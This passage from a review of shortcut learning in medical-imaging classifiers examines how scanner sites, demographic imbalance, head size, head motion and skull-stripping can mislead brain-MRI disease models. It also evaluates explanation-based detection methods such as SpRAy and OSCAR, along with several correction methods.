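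A leave-one-site-out test would have shown all of this as a sharp drop in accuracy, which an observer could have blamed on a shortcut. The study used no disease labels because disease and dataset are so closely tied in public collections that they are hard to tell apart. This is also when site information would help a disease classifier most. When the label was sex, a subtler property than the sequence, no set of features scored above 0.69 on new datasets, where guessing gives 0.50.

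Broad pretraining did help with the sequence. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, pretrained on CT and MRI scans of many parts of the body, beat an untrained network on each of the ten held-out datasets that had more than one sequence. BrainIAC and BrainFM, pretrained on brain scans, did not do significantly better than the untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov suspect that a wide mix of scanners and protocols forces a model to represent contrast in terms common to all of them, but they call this a hypothesis because they had only two models of each kind.

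## How demographic imbalance and head motion become shortcuts

Hospitals differ in the people they scan as well as in their machines. Age and sex affect the shape of the brain, and head motion blurs the image, so a network can detect all three from a scan. If they also differ between patients and controls, the network can use them to make the diagnosis. These differences are harder to deal with than scanner effects, because age and sex have real links to disease and motion blur resembles tissue loss.

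### Imbalance and under-representation

A group can be rare in a training set without creating a shortcut. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a study are Black, and half of each group, Black and non-Black, are patients. Race then doesn't predict the diagnosis, so the network can't use it as a shortcut. The network may still do worse on Black patients, because it has only 50 examples of how the disease looks in them.

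Suppose a study has 500 men and 500 women, but women make up 400 of the 500 patients and 100 of the 500 controls. Although neither sex is under-represented, patients outnumber controls 4 to 1 among the women, the same ratio as for scanner A in the earlier example. A network that recognises sex can therefore classify 80% of participants correctly without using any signs of the disease.

A network that relies on sex in this study will classify healthy women as ill and miss the disease in men, whereas a network with too few examples of a group can make both kinds of error within that group. Recruiting more people from a rare group helps with scarcity, but recruiting more women in the same 4-to-1 proportion would leave the shortcut in place.

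### Alzheimer's classifiers trained on skewed groups

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) tested how such imbalances affect the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. They first checked whether a network can recognise race and sex from structural brain scans of adults, using three collections: ADNI, OASIS-3 (which includes people at various stages of cognitive decline) and the Human Connectome Project (HCP, healthy people only). They removed the skull from each image and trained two networks, ResNet50, which is convolutional, and SwinTransformer, which relates patches of the image to one another. They analysed only Black and White participants because the collections had too few people from other groups.

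The table gives F1 scores, which combine the proportion of the network's assignments to a group that are correct and the proportion of the group's members that it identifies. A perfect score is 1. Each cell lists the score for SwinTransformer first and ResNet50 second.

| Collection | Women | White participants | Black participants | Black people in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.87, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81, 0.77 | 17 |
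| OASIS-3 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.84, 0.91 | 39 |
| HCP | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.93, 0.84 | 33 |

Labelling everyone in the ADNI test set as Black would give an F1 of 0.20 for that group, so even 0.77 is far better than guessing, though with 17 people a couple of errors shift the score noticeably. If some sites recruited more Black participants than others, the networks could have recognised race through the scanner. That can't explain the HCP result, because *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* (Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix, 2026) reports that HCP used a single modified 3-tesla machine. The networks could have used head size to recognise sex, since the team did not align the brains to a common template.

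To see whether a diagnostic network uses these attributes, Achara and colleagues built pairs of training and test sets from the ADNI scans. In a baseline pair, the mix of sexes (or races) within each diagnosis was about the same in training as in testing. In a biased pair, one group supplied most of the training patients and the other most of the training controls, and the test set reversed this. The ratio of patients to controls stayed the same. The team made two sex-biased versions and one race-biased version. The race-biased version was less skewed because ADNI has few Black participants.

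The networks trained on the sex-biased sets performed markedly worse than their baselines, and their performance dropped more on Alzheimer's disease than on normal cognition. Performance generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. The race-biased networks had smaller drops. SwinTransformer performed particularly poorly on Black people with Alzheimer's disease, perhaps because it had few examples to train on and, unlike ResNet50, was not pretrained.

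A shortcut would produce this pattern, but a scarcity of female patients could also produce much of it. If most patients in the training set are men, the network may miss Alzheimer's disease in women because it has had too few examples to learn how the disease looks in them. A training set in which women are equally rare among patients and controls would help separate the two explanations, because sex would not predict the diagnosis.

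The team looked for further evidence in Grad-CAM maps. By eye, they at first found no common pattern to show that the biased networks used features of sex or race. They then averaged each map within the regions of a brain atlas, ranked the regions by importance, and averaged the ranks over the test scans. They did this for the baseline network, for the biased network, and for a network trained to recognise the attribute itself, and calculated two differences for every region:

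B = rank in the biased network − rank in the baseline network

P = rank in the attribute network − rank in the baseline network

If the biased network has learned to use sex, the regions that became more important in it should be the ones that matter for recognising sex, so B and P should correlate. For ResNet50, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in the two sex-biased versions and 0.32 in the race-biased one. For SwinTransformer, they were 0.66 and 0.67 in the sex-biased versions and 0.08 in the race-biased one.

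These figures look stronger than they are because both differences subtract the same baseline. If the three sets of ranks vary equally and any two have the same correlation ρ, the correlation between B and P is (1 − ρ) / [2(1 − ρ)]. This equals 0.5 whatever ρ is, so a value near 0.5 can arise without any shortcut. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to allow for this, and three of the six results remained significant: the first sex-biased version with both networks, and the race-biased version with SwinTransformer. The race-biased result is puzzling because its correlation of 0.08 is well below what the shared baseline alone would tend to give. The maps therefore support a sex shortcut in one of the two sex-biased versions, but give little support for a race shortcut. The analysis also works only if researchers already suspect a particular attribute and have a baseline network trained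 on less skewed data.

### Puberty and head size in sex classification

Networks trained to predict sex show how a model can use one attribute as a proxy for another. *Exploring the Role of Explainability for Uncovering Bias* (Stanley, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained on scans of 4,547 children aged 9 to 10 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. It correctly classified 90.3% of White boys but only 81.1% of Black boys. The gap was smaller and reversed for girls, at 86.5% for White girls and 89.3% for Black girls. Attribution maps averaged within each subgroup differed in brain regions associated with pubertal development. Puberty scores also differed between the Black and White children of each sex.

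Puberty could explain the accuracy figures. The network classified Black children as girls more often than it did White children, regardless of sex. Girls usually enter puberty earlier than boys, so a network could treat signs of puberty as evidence for "girl" and misclassify boys who develop early. *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain* reports errors of this kind. The boys its classifier got wrong had higher puberty scores than the children it got right, and the girls it got wrong had lower scores.

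Puberty can be only part of what such classifiers use, though. In the same study, accuracy was 89% to 90% among children with equal puberty scores. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* examined 674 people aged 12 to 21, and its baseline network's accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 87.3% on a subset where puberty was unrelated to sex. Stanley and colleagues compared maps and puberty scores between groups but did not vary puberty while holding the rest of the scan fixed, so their maps suggest but do not prove a cause for the gap between Black and White boys.

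Head size is the more obvious cue, since male brains are on average 8% to 12% larger than female ones. *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?* (Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that classified healthy people by sex. Accuracy from T1-weighted scans ranged from 56% to 98%. Only a minority of the studies with high accuracy corrected for total intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, or tested their model on data from another scanner. In one of the reviewed studies, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues reached 90% accuracy with uncorrected grey matter volumes, but the sex differences shrank considerably once they controlled for intracranial volume.

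In *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024) report a network that was right for 87% of test scans from four public collections. To examine what contributed to this good overall score, the team divided 210 people from the test set into three equal groups by intracranial volume.

| Intracranial volume (ml) | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly |
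|---|---|---|
| 1,032 to 1,443 | 98.4% | 33.3% |
| 1,447 to 1,597 | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| 1,599 to 1,935 | 30.0% | 98.3% |

The network misclassified most men with small heads as women and most women with large heads as men. These groups are small (nine men and ten women, inferred from the figures), so the errors barely affect overall accuracy.

The attribution maps could not have revealed this. They highlighted areas such as the entorhinal cortex (next to the hippocampus) and the lower frontal lobe, which the team's radiologist found consistent with known sex differences in grey matter. The average maps for men and women were nearly identical (correlation 0.99). Head size is a property of the whole image, so no particular voxel represents it. The team also warped every map to a standard brain before averaging, which removes differences in size, and left out people the network had misclassified.

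Brains also differ by sex in ways that do not depend on size. In the pre-adolescent study, accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 87.3% among 2,464 boys and 2,464 girls matched on head size. Dibaji and colleagues also cite a study that reached 92% accuracy on grey-matter data matched for volume. A network can therefore learn other differences, but one trained on unmatched scans may still rely heavily on size. Head size could also mislead a dementia classifier. A healthy woman with a small head is likely to have a smaller hippocampus than a healthy man with a large head, and a classifier that does not allow for head size could wrongly label her as having dementia.

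### When a model may use age or sex

A doctor reading a scan considers the patient's age, because a hippocampus that is normal at 85 would be alarming at 55. Sex matters too. Dibaji and colleagues point out that Parkinson's disease is more common in men and multiple sclerosis in women, so the probability of disease before anyone looks at the scan depends on the patient's sex. They argue that a diagnostic model should improve if given this information. Women with Alzheimer's disease also often lose tissue faster than men in key brain regions, so the same scan may mean different things in men and women.

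The case for using an attribute depends on whether its association with the diagnosis exists in the population or comes only from how the study recruited participants. Age contributes to both brain changes and dementia, so its association should hold, at least roughly, at other hospitals. Many associations come partly from the population and partly from recruitment. Parkinson's disease is more common in men, but if a study recruits its patients' wives as controls, its data will greatly exaggerate the difference, and a network trained on those data will learn the exaggerated association.

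In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) treat an attribute's effect on a model as the sum of a biological effect, which may improve performance, and a shortcut effect, which may do harm. They count an effect as shortcut learning if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to define "considerably". This definition is looser than a causal one, but researchers can test for it without knowing every cause. They treat race as a social construct and consider any use of it in a prediction likely to be a shortcut.

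Even a real association between age and dementia can lead to unfair results. Suppose that half of the 80-year-olds at a memory clinic have dementia, but only a fifth of the 60-year-olds do. Suppose also that, at both ages, a shrunken hippocampus multiplies the odds of dementia by 3 and a normal one divides them by 3. For an 80-year-old, the odds are then 3 to 1 with a shrunken hippocampus and 1 to 3 with a normal one, so the most accurate prediction depends on the hippocampus. For a 60-year-old, the odds are 3 to 4 and 1 to 12, so the most accurate prediction is always "healthy". A model that makes this prediction is right for 80% of the 60-year-olds, compared with 75% if it used the hippocampus alone, but it misses every 60-year-old who has dementia.

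The model's probabilities here are correct, and no association is spurious. The harm comes from turning those probabilities into a yes or no at a 50% threshold, and a clinic that wanted to catch younger patients could set a lower one. The doctor also already knows the patient's age, so if she treats the model's score as evidence from the scan alone and then adjusts it for age, she counts age twice. Brown and colleagues also warn that a model may give too much weight to an attribute and too little to direct clinical evidence, which amounts to stereotyping.

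### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues' method, ShorT, tests whether an attribute that a model encodes also drives performance gaps between groups. They developed it on chest X-rays. Their network has shared layers that extract features, followed by one output for the disease and another for the patient's age. During training, corrections from both outputs adjust the shared layers, and the researchers multiply those from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared features carry more information about age, and a negative one makes them carry less. They trained 125 versions of the model, using 25 factors with five random starting points for each.

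They then measured how strongly each version encodes age and how unfair it is. For the first, they trained a linear model to predict age from the frozen features, as Souza and colleagues did for site, and recorded its average error in years. For the second, they estimated how the version's true positive and false positive rates change with age. A value of 0 means no steady change, and 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10% per decade of life. If the model uses age as a shortcut, versions that encode age less should be fairer, so a larger age error should go with less unfairness.

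In the original data, patients with effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, were on average only about three years older than people without it. The correlation between age error and unfairness was weak but statistically significant, at −0.22. The team then widened the age gap to 11 years by dropping some older people without effusion and some younger people with it, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they matched the ages instead, the correlation was 0.12 and no longer significant.

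These experiments also show that how well a model encodes age is, by itself, a poor guide to its disparity across ages. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on the age-matched data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data. The versions trained on the skewed data also had a slightly higher AUC, 0.90 against 0.88, so the disparity could not have been detected from overall performance.

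In a model that detects an enlarged heart, unfairness between Black and White patients increased as the model encoded race more strongly, and some versions with altered encoding were fairer than the original and just as accurate. In a model for skin conditions, people with acne were nearly 19 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as a condition that looks different in different groups or labels that vary in quality. However, the correlation for acne was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the evidence against a shortcut is not strong.

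The test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. It needs demographic records, enough people in every subgroup, and a wide range of encoding strengths. It would be harder to interpret on brain scans because ageing and Alzheimer's disease both shrink the hippocampus. Training a network to discard age may also make it discard atrophy, much as Rahbar's removal of site information destroyed information about anatomy. A change in the gap between age groups could then come from the lost information about atrophy.

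### How head motion imitates atrophy

A structural scanner builds an image from signals collected over about five minutes. If the head moves during that time, the signals become inconsistent, and the image shows blurring, faint copies of edges or fine rings. Software that measures the cortex has to find the boundary between grey and white matter. Motion weakens the contrast at that boundary, and the software usually underestimates the cortex's thickness.

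In *Head motion during MRI acquisition reduces gray matter volume and thickness estimates* (2015), 12 healthy volunteers lay still in some scans and moved in others during the same session. Their apparent grey-matter volume fell by about 0.7% for each millimetre of movement per minute, and the bias remained after the researchers excluded scans that failed a strict quality check. Even people trying to lie still moved about 3 mm per minute, according to *Tourette syndrome research highlights 2015*. If patients moved 2 mm per minute more than controls, they would appear to have lost about 1.4% of their grey matter, even without brain disease. A sedative could likewise appear to slow atrophy in a drug trial only because the people who took it moved less.

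In *Motion and morphometry in clinical populations*, Pardoe, Kucharsky Hiess and Kuzniecky (2015) estimated head motion in 2,131 people from three datasets, using a functional scan from the same session. People with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and schizophrenia all moved about 0.15 mm more, on average, than controls. People under 20 or over 40 moved more than those in between, and imaging site accounted for more of the variation in motion than diagnosis, age or sex did. Among scans that a reviewer had rated free of visible artefact, the cortex measured 0.02 mm thinner for each extra millimetre of motion.

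Multiplied together, these figures give an average difference between patients and controls of about 0.003 mm, or roughly 0.1 per cent of a cortex 2.5 mm thick. In clean scans, that difference in average thickness is too small for a classifier to tell the groups apart. But the effect of motion may be larger in scans with visible artefacts, and it varies across the brain. Pardoe and colleagues found it especially strong in the front of the temporal lobe, while the back of the brain showed the opposite effect. A network can use that whole pattern as well as the loss of contrast.

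Head motion is also correlated with age, so it can become part of an age shortcut. In *Motion‐related artifacts in structural brain images* (Savalia, Agres and colleagues, 2016), head movement increased with age among 266 healthy adults aged 20 to 89, and the same people tended to move more in each of their functional scans. A second scan is therefore unlikely to remove the bias. Networks can detect motion that people miss. *Estimating Head Motion from MR-Images* (2023) describes a network that estimates movement from scans that pass visual inspection. Bricout and colleagues trained another on clean scans with artificial motion added. Its estimates correlated at 0.71 with radiologists' ratings of real scans, and higher estimates were associated with a significantly thinner measured cortex in 12 of 15 datasets.

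Large samples do not solve the problem. *Addressing artifactual bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development* (2025) reports that visual checks found suboptimal quality in 55.1% of 11,263 scans from ABCD, the study that supplied the children for the sex classifier. The resulting measurement errors created some false associations between anatomy and clinical measures and hid some real ones.

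Researchers can include a motion estimate in their statistical models, which considerably improved the fit in nine of the 15 datasets that Bricout and colleagues examined. But if a disease makes people restless, adjusting for motion may also remove some information about the disease. Restlessness might help a classifier recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder at a new hospital, unless that hospital sedates its patients or corrects for motion during the scan. Relying on it would still be a shortcut if the classifier's builders meant it to detect differences in the brain.

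These MRI studies show that motion alters images and measurements, but not that a disease classifier uses it. *Head Motion Degrades Machine Learning Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) comes closer, using positron emission tomography (PET), which maps a radioactive tracer in the brain. Without motion correction, accuracy fell by 10% with one tracer and 5% with another. Each tracer had 20 test cases, so the drops could represent as few as two people and one person. They also show only that motion disrupts the classifier, not that the classifier uses motion as a cue for disease. The MR-ART dataset, which Bricout and colleagues used to check their estimates, would allow a more direct test. It contains scans of 148 healthy adults lying still, nodding five times and nodding ten times. If a dementia classifier gave the same person a higher disease score in the nodding scans, the increase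 would have to come from the motion.

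## The view that explanations can expose shortcuts

Researchers use attribution maps to look for shortcuts because a random test set can miss them. A network that relies on differences between scanners can score as well on such a test as one that relies on the hippocampus. Testing both networks on every possible kind of scan would distinguish them, but nobody has that many scans. An attribution map can show how the networks differ even when they give the same answers. If most of the contribution to a network's output comes from a text label in a corner of the image, the network is unsound, even if it is accurate.

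Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made this argument with photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a deep network with an older model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 pictures. Both recognised horses very accurately. Maps made with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) showed that the deep network relied on the horse and its rider. For the older classifier, the maps placed most of the relevance in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source.

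The team then confirmed what the maps suggested by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They named models that rely on such shortcuts after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions.

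### Sorting thousands of maps

A person can't inspect a map for every image in a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups. A person then only has to look at a few examples from each group.

The first step is to compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as every scan the network labels "Alzheimer's". The second is to shrink the maps to the same small size and shape so that they can be compared. With brain scans, this comparison also requires aligning the heads, so that a given voxel is in the same part of the brain in every map.

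The third step is spectral clustering, which groups the maps by how much they resemble one another. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common form of the calculation. The similarity between maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by σ. The similarities form a matrix S. The diagonal matrix D holds the sum of each row, and the calculation then finds the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

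L = I − D⁻¹S

Suppose there are four maps, two with relevance on the hippocampus and two with relevance on the edge of the skull. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. If we leave out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The large jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.36 is positive for one pair and negative for the other, so it also shows which maps belong together.

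In the fourth step, a person inspects the groups and decides whether each reflects a sensible way of recognising the class. Many researchers also draw a two-dimensional plot that places similar maps close together.

For the horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups, which were horses with riders, hurdles and other equestrian surroundings, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. It also found that in the deep network, which had looked sound, some of the relevance for "aeroplane" lay on the padding that the team had added at the borders to make the pictures square. The team had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed substantially.

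The aeroplane result is the best evidence that maps can reveal a cue nobody suspected. But SpRAy depends on differences between maps, so a cue that affects every image in much the same way will not produce a separate group of maps.

### Alzheimer's classifiers and the outline of the brain

In 2022, a group in Graz found that the explanation maps for its Alzheimer's classifier marked features outside the brain as crucial. An obvious remedy is skull-stripping, a routine step in which software labels each voxel as brain or not brain and sets the non-brain voxels to zero. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, examines whether this step introduces a new cue.

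In a T1-weighted scan, dark fluid surrounds the brain, with the skull and scalp beyond it. Skull-stripping sets everything outside the brain to zero, which leaves a sharp step in brightness around its edge. A small convolutional filter can easily detect this step. The outline also carries information about the disease, because tissue loss changes the brain's shape. The team warped every brain to a standard template, but this corrects only part of the difference.

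The study used 3-tesla scans from ADNI, 990 of them from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people matched for age and sex. All scans of one person went into the same training, validation or test set. The team prepared each scan in eight ways. They either kept the whole head or stripped the skull, and either kept the grey levels or turned the image black and white at one of three thresholds. Each threshold was a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter, and every voxel above it became white.

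At the lowest threshold, nearly everything inside a skull-stripped brain turns white, leaving little more than a silhouette. The ventricles begin to matter at the middle threshold, and the hippocampus at the highest. For each of the eight versions, the team trained a small network up to 30 times, using ten data splits and three random starting points. The table gives average accuracy on ADNI test scans and on scans from two studies in Graz.

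| Version of the scan | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, Graz | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, Graz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels kept | 71.1% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 52.5% | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% | 81.6% | about 68% |

On ADNI, stripping the skull raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in scans that kept their grey levels. Removing the grey levels from stripped scans lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and not at all at the highest threshold. The contrast between grey and white matter therefore added little to what the network could learn from shape.

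The team used exact McNemar tests to compare the network trained on stripped grey-level scans with each of the other seven. This test uses only the scans that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two networks are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that gets such a scan right. For example, if one network is right on 30 of 50 such scans, the p-value is about 0.20, which is weak evidence of a difference.

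After correction for multiple testing, 120 of 600 comparisons of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were significant (the supplementary table lists 122). The three stripped black-and-white versions accounted for only 8, 1 and 4 of these, and the whole-head version with the highest threshold accounted for 7. Nearly all the rest came from the other three whole-head versions, which generally did worse.

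The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the networks were equally good. The correction for so many tests is strict, and the smallest difference in accuracy that reached significance was 10 points. The tests also treat scans as independent, although each patient contributed about six on average. The average accuracies are better evidence for the same conclusion, since the differences between stripped versions are no larger than the variation between training runs.

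### What the maps add to the accuracy figures

The accuracies show that the outline of the brain is nearly sufficient for this task, but not that a network trained on ordinary stripped scans uses it. The silhouette network could learn only from the outline, whereas the grey-level network had the whole brain and could have reached 81.6% by using the hippocampus and ignoring the outline.

The evidence that the network used the outline comes from LRP maps, which the team computed for the test scans and averaged. In the network trained on stripped grey-level scans, most of the relevance lay along the boundary of the tissue. Its maps also resembled those of the stripped black-and-white networks, with average correlations of 0.58, 0.56 and 0.51 from the lowest threshold to the highest. Correlations with the whole-head networks' maps were only 0.08 to 0.23. The silhouette maps were the most similar,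 and Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on the volume and shape of the brain mask.

Part of this similarity comes from LRP itself, which gives each voxel relevance in proportion to its value, so every black voxel outside a stripped brain scores zero. Any two maps of stripped scans therefore share a large empty region with the same border, whatever the networks have learned. The empty region has less effect on the overlap between the most relevant voxels, which was modest. The voxels holding the top 10% of relevance in the grey-level and black-and-white networks shared 15% to 17% of their combined area, compared with at most 1% for the whole-head networks. The conclusion also assumes that LRP describes this network correctly, which requires a separate test.

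The team also applied SpRAy to the scans and their maps, reduced to 2 mm resolution. The article's discussion cites no particular cluster in support, so the evidence for the outline's role is the average maps and their similarity. A more direct test, which the study did not include, would be to move or soften the mask's border in a test scan without altering the brain inside it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

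Whether the outline counts as a shortcut depends on what the network's builders wanted it to learn. Loss of brain volume is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, and Tinauer and colleagues describe volume measurements as well established. They call this shortcut learning because preprocessing introduced the edge and steered the network towards it and away from finer changes in the tissue. Relying on the outline is risky in practice because it depends on the software as well as on the brain. If the software cuts slightly closer on images from one scanner, every brain from that scanner will look smaller.

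The Graz scans provide some evidence of this danger. There are 401 scans of healthy people from a stroke prevention study and 358 scans of patients from a dementia registry, all prepared in the same way as the ADNI scans. The network trained on stripped grey-level scans was about 9 points less accurate on the Graz scans, while the whole-head network was just as accurate as before, so skull-stripping no longer gave an advantage. Tinauer and colleagues also found that stripping introduced a systematic difference in brain volume between ADNI and Graz.

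That difference can't explain the whole pattern. Two of the black-and-white networks that used unstripped, whole-head scans also fell to about 52%, roughly what a network would get by calling everyone in Graz healthy. Fixed thresholds may transfer badly to new scanners. The patients and controls in Graz also came from different studies, so site effects could have helped or hindered any of the networks. The team had tuned the network's design on stripped ADNI scans, which may have put the whole-head versions at a disadvantage in the ADNI comparison.

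### Comparing a disease network with a network for sex

The outline of the brain has a location that anyone can see on a map. Sex does not, although a network can recognise it from a scan. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present a method for such cues called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations). It extends the comparison of region rankings in the group's earlier study of race and sex in Alzheimer's classifiers. It works as follows:

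1. Train three networks. The test network is the disease classifier under suspicion. The baseline network learns the same diagnosis from data in which the sexes are roughly balanced within each diagnosis. The attribute network learns to predict sex from the same balanced data.
2. Compute an attribution map for each network on every test image. The team mostly used Grad-CAM.
3. Divide all the maps into the same regions, average the scores within each region, and rank the regions by importance. For brain scans, the team used an atlas with 95 regions.
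4. Take the median rank of each region over all test images. Each network now has a single list of ranks, called its rank profile.
5. Use the baseline network's profile to predict the test network's profile by linear regression, and keep the errors. Do the same for the attribute network, then correlate the two sets of errors.

The result is a partial correlation. It is high if the regions that matter more to the disease classifier than expected from the baseline also matter more than expected for recognising sex. Multiplying a region's two standardised errors gives its contribution to the correlation, and the software can display these contributions as a map. The team tested significance by shuffling the region labels 10,000 times.

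The earlier study subtracted the baseline's ranks from those of both other networks, which could produce a correlation of 0.5 without any shortcut. Regression reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If every pair of profiles has the same positive correlation ρ, the partial correlation is ρ / (1 + ρ), which is 0.44 when ρ is 0.8 and is always below 0.5. A general preference for the same regions could therefore produce a moderate score but, under this assumption, not a very high one.

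Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on shortcuts they had created. In a dataset of celebrity faces, they made nearly all the blond people women and nearly all the others men. In a set of chest X-rays, they linked fluid around the lungs to sex in the same way. For the ADNI classifier, only 8 of the 467 training scans with Alzheimer's disease came from women, and only 21 of the 880 healthy scans came from men.

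The table gives results for the ResNet50 network. The last two columns show how well a simple classifier could predict sex from the internal features of the test and baseline networks.

| Task | Partial correlation | Sex from test network, AUC | Sex from baseline network, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in faces | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Fluid in chest X-rays | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
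| Alzheimer's disease in brain scans | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The baseline networks encoded sex almost as strongly as the test networks, with all partial correlations well above 0.5. But the baseline networks' lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and label was higher, so checking only whether a network encodes sex would have missed the difference between the two groups.

The team also checked that the partial correlation falls when the shortcut weakens. As they increased the share of training images that broke the link between attribute and label from almost none to 40%, the partial correlation fell and accuracy in the worst group rose. The correlation moved towards zero for X-rays but became negative for faces. Achara and colleagues suggest that it becomes negative when the cue has a definite location, as a beard does, and the network comes to rely on other regions. The partial correlations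 for faces were also stable when the team retrained the networks from different random starting points.

The strongest check was an intervention on the network's internal features. On the faces, the team used the region map to weaken features in the suspect regions and strengthen those in the regions shared with the baseline. ResNet50's accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. Maps with their values moved elsewhere gave no such improvement on average, so the locations mattered. On X-rays, the same treatment raised that accuracy only from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and did not help the second network. The team did not try it on brain scans, so the evidence for the Alzheimer's classifier remains a correlation between maps.

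OSCAR needs a label for the suspected attribute and enough data to train a balanced baseline, but nobody has to mark the shortcut in the images. Someone with those resources can also expose the bias without any maps, by comparing accuracy across the four combinations of sex and diagnosis on a balanced test set. Achara and colleagues did this first. OSCAR adds a location for the cue and a measure of how closely the disease classifier's evidence resembles the sex classifier's. It is uncertain how well OSCAR would work on a typical clinical dataset, because few are as skewed as the ADNI training set, which included only two women with Alzheimer's disease.

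### Detection and repair under harder conditions

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and methods for correcting a network once someone has found a misleading cue. They made nine datasets, each with one known misleading cue, from synthetic squares, celebrity faces, microscope images from two hospitals of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and microscope images of ovarian follicles. None contained brain scans. Eight of the datasets had only 1,000 training and validation images, with as few as 10 in the rarest combination of class and cue. The follicle dataset kept its natural imbalance. Its mature follicles tend to be large, but size is not the proper criterion for maturity.

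SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares, where the cue was background brightness. It gave usable labels on five of the nine datasets and failed on the other four, including both in which the cue was a person's gender. On one of the five, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have reproduced their results. Clear-looking heatmaps did not guarantee success, and on the squares, maps that looked poor often produced very good clusters.

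In two of the failures, SpRAy grouped the images by other features. It separated tissue images with a black bar across them, and it sorted faces by background colour. Both features were probably linked to the labels by chance in these small datasets. Finding the black bar would have been useful to someone searching without a particular suspicion, but it was a distraction from labelling the hospital's staining colour.

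All four correction methods require information about which images contain the cue, but they use it differently. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

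Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, so the rare ones count as much as the common ones.

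| Method | Mean of nine datasets, true cue labels | Follicles, true cue labels | Follicles, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8% | 82.7% | 76.1% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 84.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% (uses no cue labels) |

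The three methods based on explanations did better on average than the other two. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation came first on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favours it. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert, which gave the method information that the others lacked. The method brought no improvement on one of the tissue datasets, and they could not work out why, because judging altered tissue images requires a pathologist.

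Errors in the SpRAy labels also carried over into the correction. On the follicle dataset, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels did worse than no correction. Part of the problem was how the final version of each network was chosen. In most of the datasets, the validation set contained only two images from each rare group, so a poor version could score best by chance. The follicle test set also had only about 150 images, so differences of two or three points there mean little.

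### What made the successes possible

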